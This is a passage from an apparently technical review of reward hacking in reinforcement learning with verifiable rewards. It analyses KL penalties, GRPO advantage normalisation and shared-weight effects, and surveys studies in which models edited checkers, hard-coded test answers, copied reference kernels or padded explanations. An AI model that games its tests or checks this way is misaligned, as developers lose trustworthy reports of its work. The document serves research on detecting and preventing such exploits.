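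Even with a capped reward, if β is too small, the policy on the hard repair ends up with a proxy reward near 1 and almost no true utility, because the KL penalty for moving 11.5 nats from the reference policy is smaller than the reward gained.

### The penalty does not change the mix of accepted attempts

Most tasks have correct solutions that the policy can find, and these receive a reward of 1, just as exploits do. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Li and colleagues describe RLVR as a filter for this reason. If the reference policy produces 20 correct solutions for every exploit on some task, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. The coefficient only determines how often the policy passes. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy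 approaches the reference policy with its rejected attempts removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion.

The exploit share on each task therefore depends on the exploit's base rate relative to the honest solution's. Suppose the reference policy solves an easy repair honestly 20% of the time and a hard one once in 100 million attempts, and each repair has an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵. The exploit share is 10⁻⁵ / (0.2 + 10⁻⁵), or about 0.005%, on the easy repair and 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵), or 99.9%, on the hard one.

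These shares stay fixed as training proceeds along the path of best policies, but the exploit share over both tasks together does not.

| KL coefficient | Easy repair: attempts accepted | Hard repair: attempts accepted | Exploit share over both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 18% | 15% |
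| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 50% |

Before training, nearly all accepted attempts come from the easy repair, where almost every one is correct. As the penalty weakens, the policy starts passing the hard repair as well, and exploits on that task enter the total. This raises the pooled share of exploits from 0.01% to 50%, which could be misread as a shift in the policy's preference from honest work to exploits, although the policy has not come to prefer exploits on either task.

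Li and colleagues give a formula for this effect. From the reference policy to the limit of a vanishing penalty, the pooled share changes by −Cov(a, s) / mean(a), where a is the reference policy's acceptance rate on a task, s is the exploit share on that task, and the covariance is taken over tasks. The pooled share therefore rises if the exploit share tends to be higher on tasks that the reference policy seldom passes, and falls in the opposite case. The paper's test environment consists of 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepts the right answer and one designated wrong answer. In that environment, the effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

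The filter result means that a KL penalty limits a rare exploit and an equally rare correct solution in the same way. Keeping the exploit on the hard repair below 1% of attempts requires a β of about 0.145. At that setting, a correct solution to another hard task, with the same base rate of 10⁻⁵ and no competing exploit, also stays below 1%. Developers who train a model on tasks it can barely solve want these rare solutions to become common.

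The result also depends on the rewards being exactly equal, and the smaller β is, the more a slight difference matters. Suppose the developers add a bonus for short solutions, and the exploit on the easy repair earns 0.01 more than an honest fix because it needs fewer lines. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.01 multiplies the exploit's odds by only 1.1. At β = 0.001, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000, and the exploit share goes from 0.005% to 52%. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about diversity, showing that at β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

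Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. Dymetman points out that at β = 0, all policies that always pass score the same. A policy scores 1 whether it passes only with correct solutions, only with exploits, or with the reference policy's mix of the two. Which one emerges depends on the training process, which moves away from the filter result in both directions for reasons the next section explains.

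Adding the penalty back restores the reference policy's mix, whether or not that mix was good. Li and colleagues saw this on the multiplication problems when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. Training without a penalty had lowered the exploit share by about 10 percentage points. With β at 0.3, the share returned to its starting value and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

### The coefficients in published recipes

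The penalties in these examples are much stronger than those in most current training recipes. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used coefficient. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses it for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes up to 32,768 tokens per answer. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses it for mathematics, logic puzzles and an agent that searches for information. *Through the Valley* (2025), on training small models to reason at length, uses 0.0001.

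At β = 0.001, raising an exploit's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 1 incurs a penalty of 0.0115 and increases the reward by 1. On a task the model can't solve honestly, the penalty would keep the exploit to fewer than half of attempts only if its base rate were below e^(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. In practice, a penalty of this size would not rule out any exploit that training could find.

Like GLM-4.5 and Olmo, several other training recipes drop the KL penalty. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to repair software repositories, removes it. The KL coefficient is zero in *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, and in the reasoning runs of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trains small coding models on short Python problems without a reference model. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*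 (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the training library Prime-RL also seems to have dropped its KL term. Such recipes usually still clip each update, which limits how far the policy moves in one step, but many small steps can add up to a large distance.

Some developers of software agents do keep a KL penalty. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) subtracts β times the log-ratio of the whole response's probabilities from the reward. *One to More, More to One* (2026) also puts a KL term in the reward, citing the risk that the policy drifts from a fixed reference over a long training run.

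Developers keep penalties weak mostly to protect performance. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics at coefficients from 0.05 to 1, and higher values led to lower scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports more mixed results for a model with half a billion parameters. It compares a KL penalty with a method that rehearses solutions found earlier in training, measuring the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. On a mathematical task, that chance was 21% with a coefficient of 0.3 and 82% with rehearsal. On a task named PantryPlan, where the untrained model's answers were already varied, the same coefficient did slightly better than rehearsal, 83% against 80%. So a penalty strong enough to affect a one-in-100,000 exploit does not always ruin performance, but a developer has to expect significantly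 lower performance on some tasks.

The effect of a coefficient also depends on the reference policy. The DeepSeek recipe replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, and the divergence then starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training reaches the best policy in every round, k rounds at β have the same result as one round at β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(U/β) again. On the hard repair, one round at β = 0.1 takes the exploit to 18% of attempts. A second round, with that policy as the new reference, takes it to 99.98%, as a single round at β = 0.05 would. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the equivalence is incomplete in practice, because resets gave a clearly higher true reward than a smaller coefficient did in their experiments with learned reward models.

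### Adding up the divergence or averaging it

The KL divergence of a trajectory is the sum of contributions from the tokens the model writes. A tool's output contributes nothing because, once the model has issued the command, the output has the same probability under both policies. Shah and colleagues treat this sum as the quantity the penalty is meant to control. Some implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can matter more than the choice of β when the trajectory is long.

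Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens in an attempt at the hard repair, and training has made the exploit certain. The total KL divergence is 11.5 nats, an average of 0.00058 nats per token.

| Charge against a reward of 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence summed over the trajectory | 1.15 | 0.0115 |
| Divergence averaged over 20,000 tokens | 0.000058 | 0.00000058 |

At β = 0.1, the summed penalty exceeds the reward for passing, while the averaged penalty is negligible. Averaging divides the coefficient by 20,000, so a developer would have to set β to 2,000 to get the same effect as β = 0.1 with summing. Agents can write many more than 20,000 tokens. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows its software agents 200 turns and a context of 256,000 tokens, including tool output.

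A KL penalty averaged over tokens also shrinks when the agent writes more. If the agent pads its work with another 20,000 tokens that the reference policy would also have written, the total divergence stays at 11.5 nats and the average halves.

Dividing the KL penalty by the number of tokens weakens it relative to the reward only if the reward isn't divided too. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task and gives the resulting score to every token in the attempt. The formula in *DeepTool* sums these scores and the KL terms over all tokens and divides both by the same count, so their balance is the same as in the summed version. The 20,000-fold weakening occurs when a program subtracts the average divergence per token from a reward for the entire attempt. The relative strength of the penalty can therefore differ between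 two recipes with the same β by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the trajectory.

GRPO also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO divides the scores by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and adds the KL term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of subtracting it from the reward. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24. Dividing by it makes the reward about four times as large relative to the penalty, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.00024. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never above 0.5, so the division always weakens the penalty by at least half relative to the reward. The effect is strongest when passes are rare, as they are when a policy first finds an exploit.

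The effect of the KL term also depends on whether it is in the reward or the loss. Programs can't sum over every possible trajectory, so they estimate the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the sampled tokens. Shah and colleagues show that subtracting K1 from the reward moves the policy in the right direction on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy. If K1 is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero. Whatever its coefficient, the term then adds noise without a working penalty, and several of the runs in the paper became unstable.

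GRPO usually puts a different estimate, K3, in the loss. Shah and colleagues found training with it stable, but its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. Forward KL penalizes a policy for abandoning what the reference policy usually does, and adds almost no penalty if the new behavior was rare under the reference. If a single token decides whether the agent exploits the hard repair, raising the exploit's probability from almost zero to 90% gives a forward KL of 2.3 nats, whether its base rate was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

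GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the best policy for a forward KL penalty. In the single-token case, their formula gives an exploit rate of about 1 − β for any very rare exploit and any β well below 1. At β = 0.1, the exploit makes up 90% of attempts, compared with 18% under the ordinary penalty. Keeping it to half of attempts would take a β of 0.5, 500 times the value GX-Chen and colleagues call common.

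## Why does training amplify some exploits and suppress others?

The formula for the best policy covers every exploit with a non-zero base rate, however small. But training can only reinforce attempts that the policy has made, and it adjusts one set of network weights for all tasks. A trained policy can therefore have many more or many fewer exploits than the best policy.

### Whether training ever samples the exploit

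If an exploit has base rate q, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

In a million attempts, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵ appears about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is below 0.005%. An exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁸ has about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Yet at β = 0.05, on a task with no other way to pass, the best policy would use the rarer exploit in 83% of its attempts.

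A single rewarded attempt may not be enough to make an exploit common either. Suppose it makes the exploit ten times as likely, raising its probability per attempt from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. The next million attempts would still have only about a 10% chance of including the exploit.

N counts only the attempts in which the exploit would work. If the developers spread a million attempts over 1,000 repair tasks, each task gets 1,000. An exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵ that works on just one of those tasks has a 1% chance of appearing, while one that works on all of them is almost certain to appear.

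The policies in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem have no such limit and can rely on rewards that the reference policy earns once in a trillion attempts. Under the Pareto tail, the highest reward in a run of a million attempts would typically be only around 1,000. However, the discovery formula assumes a fixed base rate, and training can raise that rate through intermediate steps, as it did for the word "the" in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues.

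Some exploits go undiscovered. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on rewards that favour irrelevant features of an answer. In two settings, the model never learned to exploit the bias. One bias favoured a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and the other favoured a rigid format in answers to medical questions. The paper attributes this to the rarity of both features and predicts that the model would find them with much longer training, but does not test this.

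*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defines the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are exploits. Sampling more attempts per problem made the onset earlier, which the paper attributes to earlier discovery. But the initial exploit rate predicted the onset poorly, and a policy that began with more exploits sometimes took much longer to reach it. Chance also matters a lot, since estimates of a recipe's median onset from five real runs of that recipe were off by 24% on average.

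### How GRPO scores a lone success

GRPO standardises each reward within its group:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one attempt in a group of G passes, the mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The pass then scores √(G − 1), and each failure scores −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, the pass scores about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

| Attempts that pass | Score of a pass | Score of a failure |
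|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern: the score of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as correct answers become common. The exact scores depend on the implementation. For example, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, so the only pass in a group of eight scores 2.47.

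GRPO therefore gives a lone pass seven times the score of a pass on a task where seven attempts succeed, even if the lone pass is an exploit. On a task the policy can barely solve, the lone pass is quite likely to be one. On the hard repair, where exploits are a thousand times more common than correct solutions, it nearly always is.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Kevin* when they trained models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. They suggest that when a model can't produce correct kernels, the exploits are probably the only attempts with a positive reward and get "disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization" (GRPO's standardising). This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model without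 standardising. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which still produced some exploits.

Dividing by the standard deviation only partly explains why training favors a lone exploit, so dropping the division would weaken the effect without removing it. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) presents alongside GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875, and a pass in a group with seven passes gets 0.125. That is a ratio of seven, the same as under GRPO. Compared with a pass in a group where half succeed, the lone pass gets 1.75 times the advantage under Dr. GRPO and 2.65 times under GRPO.

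The division has a larger effect when rewards are nearly equal. Suppose all eight attempts pass, and one of them is an exploit that earns an extra 0.01 for being short. GRPO gives the exploit a score of 2.65, the same as if it were the only pass. Under the best policy at β = 0.1, the extra 0.01 would multiply its odds by only 1.1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) identifies agents that rarely succeed as the extreme case, because when every attempt in a group fails, a tiny supplementary reward can account for all the variation in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with a noisy learned reward but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one.

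Standardising also bounds heavy-tailed rewards, because no attempt in a group of eight can score above 2.65. Suppose the developers reward the date function by its speed-up, and one attempt tampers with the clock while the other seven are honest. The tampered attempt scores about 2.65 whether it reports a speed-up of 1,000 or 10 million, so making the exploit more extreme gains almost nothing.

Training still pushes the model towards the exploit. If one attempt reports a speed-up of a million, honest speed-ups of 1.2 and 3 in the same group differ by only 0.000005 in score, so the model learns almost nothing from the group about writing faster code. The size of an exploit can still matter when two exploits occur in the same group. In a group with one speed-up of a million, one of 1,000 and six honest attempts, the larger exploit scores 2.65 and the smaller one −0.38, so training discourages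 the smaller exploit almost as much as it discourages the honest attempts.

### When exploits outgrow correct solutions

A positive score makes accepted attempts more common relative to rejected ones. Whether the exploit share rises depends on how training affects exploits compared with correct solutions. Moya and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the share rises, assuming that training moves the weights in very small steps in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

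They divide attempts into correct ones (G), exploits (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that group more likely. If p is the acceptance rate and h is the exploit share, the gradient of the expected reward is

p(1 − p) · [ (s_G − s_N) + h · (s_H − s_G) ].

The log-odds of exploits against correct solutions change at a rate equal to the dot product of this gradient with s_H − s_G:

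p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The exploit share grows exactly when the expression in brackets is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term "correctness-to-hack leakage". This term is positive if weight changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct attempts. For example, an agent that learns to read bug reports more closely might get better at repairing date functions and even better at special-casing the quoted dates. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted attempts, so a growing exploit share strengthens its own growth if the gradients stay the same.

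For a policy with one adjustable number for each of three outcomes (correct, exploit and rejected), the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2h, so the exploit share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Whichever way of passing is more common therefore becomes more common relative to the other, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty would keep their ratio fixed. Li and colleagues derive the same tendency and call it "rich-get-richer".

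If this simple policy begins with 20% correct attempts and 10% exploits, the exploit share of passing attempts falls from 33% to about 7% by the time the policy passes 99% of its attempts. If the starting rates are swapped, that share rises from 67% to about 93%. Every pass earns a reward of 1 in both cases, so the starting proportions alone determine which behaviour dominates.

The threshold moves when correct solutions and exploits depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues tested this on contextual bandits, simple problems in which each attempt is a single choice. When the initial exploit share was 0.1, the rate of correct attempts rose along with the reward. At 0.3, the exploit share and the acceptance rate rose together, while the rate of correct attempts rose at first and then fell. At 0.5, the rate of correct attempts fell throughout. This rate starts to fall once the growing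 exploit share removes more correct attempts than the rising acceptance rate adds.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on 2.2%.

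Competition from correct solutions may also explain why task order affects when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier when a model was given easy problems first than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct attempts are then rare and offer the exploit little competition.

### Exploits that work on many tasks

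In the digit-replacement task, copying the hint earned a reward on every prompt, while each correct answer required applying the rules to different digits. Li and colleagues used their 64 multiplication problems to isolate the effect of one exploit working on many prompts. Their network, with about 100,000 parameters, assigned a probability to each of the 100 two-digit answers, so they could calculate the exploit share exactly. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, which kept its false-positive rate at one in 99, and they varied only how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

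The exploit share before training was 0.128. When every problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced the share to 0.025 on average, and true accuracy was 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 0.160, and true accuracy was 84%.

The explanation lies in the shared weights, through which an update on one problem changes the answers to others. Suppose the policy passes each problem with probability p and gives some wrong answer the same probability everywhere. A problem that accepts the wrong answer pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A problem that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to p. If a fraction f of the problems accept it, the net push is

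f(1 − p) − (1 − f)p = f − p.

A wrong answer therefore gains from sharing as long as it works on a larger fraction of problems than the policy currently passes. The pass rate rises during training, so the policy may adopt an exploit early and drop it later.

In a real network, f must be weighted by how often the model gives the wrong answer on each problem and how strongly the problems affect each other. For example, when a quarter of the problems accepted the same wrong answer, those problems already had 68% of the model's probability for that answer. Li and colleagues also caution that an update has other effects that are about as large as this one.

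A control experiment supports the role of shared weights. The researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network and trained each copy on that problem alone. Each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer had raised the final exploit share by about 2 percentage points with shared weights, but the increase with separate copies was 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies still reached 96% accuracy.

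The 0.160 figure is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks. It is the mean of ten runs with different random seeds, which ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56. The median was 0.11, below the starting value, and without the highest run the mean would be 0.114. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also changes the result. Li and colleagues reported results for the smallest rate that nearly maximised the checker's reward. At the next rate up, when all problems accepted the same answer, the exploit share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points overall. At the two largest rates, training amplified even a wrong answer that worked on only one problem.

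The comparison between widely and narrowly accepted wrong answers holds up. In 10 of 11 combinations of training method and learning rate, the exploit share ended higher when more problems accepted the same wrong answer, and the exception was a run that diverged. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the exploit share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and rose by 66 when it worked on all of them. Training switched from suppressing the exploit to amplifying it when about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer.

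This matters for developers who must choose which flaws to repair. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer eliminates as many errors as removing all 64 individual ones. At the higher learning rate, true accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared answer than after removing the individual ones, with a standard error of 9. At the lower rate, the gap was 8 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

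Li and colleagues suggest that conflicting results in larger models might be explained by whether tasks share an exploit. In Zhang's experiments with leaky test suites, each flaw belonged to one task, and rewarded errors did not grow within tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), editing the test file worked on every task, and one coding model's exploit rate on a separate benchmark rose from 4% before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 41% after. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the weighted fraction f for either study. The shared exploit in their own experiments is also a single two-digit string, which is much simpler than a shared habit of cheating.

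One of the loopholes Deng and colleagues studied fits the hypothesis. The prompts showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those tests still earned the full reward. Among such attempts, ordinary wrong solutions were at first much more common than hard-coded answers, but hard-coded answers eventually dominated. A wrong solution passes because of some peculiarity of the problem, whereas hard-coding the examples works on nearly every problem. Deng and colleagues also used a fitted simulator to estimate how strongly exploits on one problem encourage exploits on others. One attempt at the top-ranked problem returned fixed answers for three inputs and zero for everything else.

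### Why a checker's error rate is a poor guide

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. Their two models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors that followed a pattern had very different effects.

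When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy improved and then levelled off too low. The model learned to begin with "Certainly!" but still mostly did the sums properly. When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Either word gets a wrong answer a reward of 1, so the proxy error is the same size, but accuracy differs because of what the model usually writes along with the word.

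Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with three-word phrases as triggers. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases could still spread if they went with right answers. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers became rarer and had no effect on training, much as the less common way of passing becomes less frequent in the three-outcome policy. But even the rare phrases were fairly common, because the researchers chose candidates that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about exploits with a base rate of 10⁻⁵ on tasks where nothing else passes.

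Reducing a checker's error rate can make the outcome worse. In one version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum. By about step 50, nearly every attempt passed, so the scores carried almost no information and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range by allowing errors on only one side of the true sum. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, presumably because it steadily pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

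Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies graded rewards in a setting where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A language model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. The true reward combined precision (how many of the cited features mattered) with recall (how many of the necessary features the model cited). The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on this reward and on seven degraded versions of it. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731. Two figures in the table come from runs with different seeds.

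| Reward used in training | True reward afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Pays for any set of features that determines the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | The model padded its explanations |
| Pays for recall but not precision | 0.692 | The model padded its explanations |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps gave no signal |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise diluted the signal |
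| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses an LLM judge to identify the cited features | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The model can reach the padding exploit gradually. Citing another feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so lengthening the list never lowers the reward. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the degraded reward on new cases ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

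The harmless rewards often gave an explanation the wrong value but seldom ranked two explanations in the wrong order. If an error raises the reward of every attempt at a task by the same amount, subtracting the group mean removes it. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each reward's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. In their main set of runs, the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to the product of the selection error and the fraction of training steps that gave any signal. For the same product, rewards that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it.

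They repeated the experiments with other software, models and training settings. The reward for sufficient sets did damage in all ten repetitions, and in seven of them the damage was more than two standard errors. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Overestimates again did more damage, but the data were too noisy to establish how much more.

One comparison suggests that a model has to be good enough to benefit from an exploit. A version of Phi-3.5-mini started with a true reward of 0.672, and training on a degraded reward lowered it by only 0.017, which is within the noise. After more fine-tuning had raised the starting reward to 0.764, training on the same degraded reward lowered it by 0.087.

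## How common are exploits before, during and after training?

The policies in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem exploit rarely and gain a very large reward each time. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 1,000,000, the policy raises its average reward by 20 points by behaving differently in about one attempt in 100,000. A developer who read 1,000 of its transcripts would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual. If environment exploits worked this way, exploit rates would stay close to zero while the reward climbed.

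Measured exploit rates behave differently. In some training runs exploits stay about as common as at the start, and in others they grow until they account for most of the reward. Several measurements come from small experiments. Zhang trained coding models on a weak test suite, and *Countdown-Code* used number puzzles whose checker the model could edit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a model to find logical rules. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four models contest problems and a test program they could tamper with.

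Developers have also published figures from their own training. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the training of agents with 27 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers one model with 310 billion parameters and another with about a trillion. In the table, "seeded" means that the model saw examples or descriptions of exploits before reinforcement learning, and dashes mark missing figures.

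| Study | Model and task | What the figures count | At the start | Later or overall | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, short Python problems | Rewarded attempts that fail stricter tests | 14.5% | 15.2% | 0 |
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | Exploits among all attempts | — | 60% | — |
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5-7B, seeded, number puzzles | Exploits among all attempts | near 0 | 85–96% | — |
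| *Countdown-Code* | Llama-3.1-8B, seeded, number puzzles | Exploits among all attempts | near 0 | near 0 | — |
| Helff and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, rule finding | Reward from exploits, out of 10 points | near 0 | 3.5 | — |
| Hu and colleagues | Four models (7–14B), contest problems, exploits described in the prompt | Exploits among rewarded attempts | — | nearly all | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | The same four models, seeded | Exploits among all attempts | — | rose in all four | 0.01 |
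| Zhang and colleagues (Maco-RL) | 27B agent, feature development | Exploits among rewarded attempts | — | 43% | 0 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 310B and 1T agents, mixed tasks | Confirmed exploits among all attempts | below 2% | below 2% | 0 |

The rows are hard to compare because some figures are fractions of all attempts and others are fractions of rewarded attempts. The Maco-RL team reports both for one early run. Exploits made up 12.33% of all attempts at feature development and 42.84% of the rewarded ones, which implies that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward. The MiMo figure is a fraction of all attempts, so exploits could have made up more than 2% of the attempts that passed the tests.

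### Wrong programs that did not spread

Zhang's experiment studied flaws that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, checks each answer with about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained one model on the original tests and an identical one on the extra tests, using the same 250 exercises, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. An attempt counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, including how large a loss of ability would count as harm.

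Before training, 15.3% of the model's passing answers were false positives. The figure was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false positives, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Its breakdown by exercise fits the higher figures better. On the 77 exercises where a pre-training audit had found weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. If every exercise supplied the same number of passes, those rates would average 15.6%.

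Training on the weak original tests did little measurable harm. On problems neither model had seen, the model trained on those tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind the other model, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The interval is well inside the registered margin of 1.5 points, but the experiment could not reliably detect a true loss smaller than that margin.

Some false positives are correct programs, because the extra tests contain mistakes. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and judged 47.57% to be wrong programs, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest included correct code that a faulty extra test rejected, and programs that failed on inputs the exercise didn't allow. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang refined the audit rules, but these refinements could only remove programs from the count of wrong ones. Roughly 7% of rewarded attempts were therefore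 exploits in the strict sense. They look like ordinary mistakes and count as exploits only because the definition doesn't depend on intent.

Training could have made these mistakes more common, because in about 12% of the groups that contained a pass, every pass was a false positive, and training reinforced only those. Even so, the model did not settle on any particular wrong program. On the exercise with the largest persistent flaw, it wrote 55 genuinely wrong programs, all different. Zhang also took fresh samples from untrained models and looked at 11 recurring errors. For nine, the untrained models' false positives gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Training seems to have kept rewarding errors the models already made, much as the filter result for pass-or-fail rewards predicts.

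Two other small models gave similar results. The false-positive share fell slightly for a DeepSeek coding model and stayed flat for Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps, in case 400 had been too few, and again found no increase in the share. This is good evidence for the DeepSeek model but weak evidence for the Llama model, because the Llama test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

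### Exploits that took over

In *Countdown-Code*, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the checking program. The training reward depends on whether the checking program accepts the result. The experimenters separately test the expression against the original puzzle, so they know exactly which passes are exploits.

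The researchers first trained eight off-the-shelf models on the puzzles. Only two learned to exploit the checker, and the other six got better at arithmetic. The researchers then added a common preparatory step, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it had occasionally cheated. The filter kept any exploit that passed, so about 1.2% of the retained solutions, fewer than 200, were exploits.

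After this step, the models still exploited the environment in almost none of their attempts. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, exploits were becoming more common in several of them. The exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find.

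The 96% figure comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-7B always picked its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, which is the setting that matters for the KL divergence, it exploited the environment in 85.0% of attempts.

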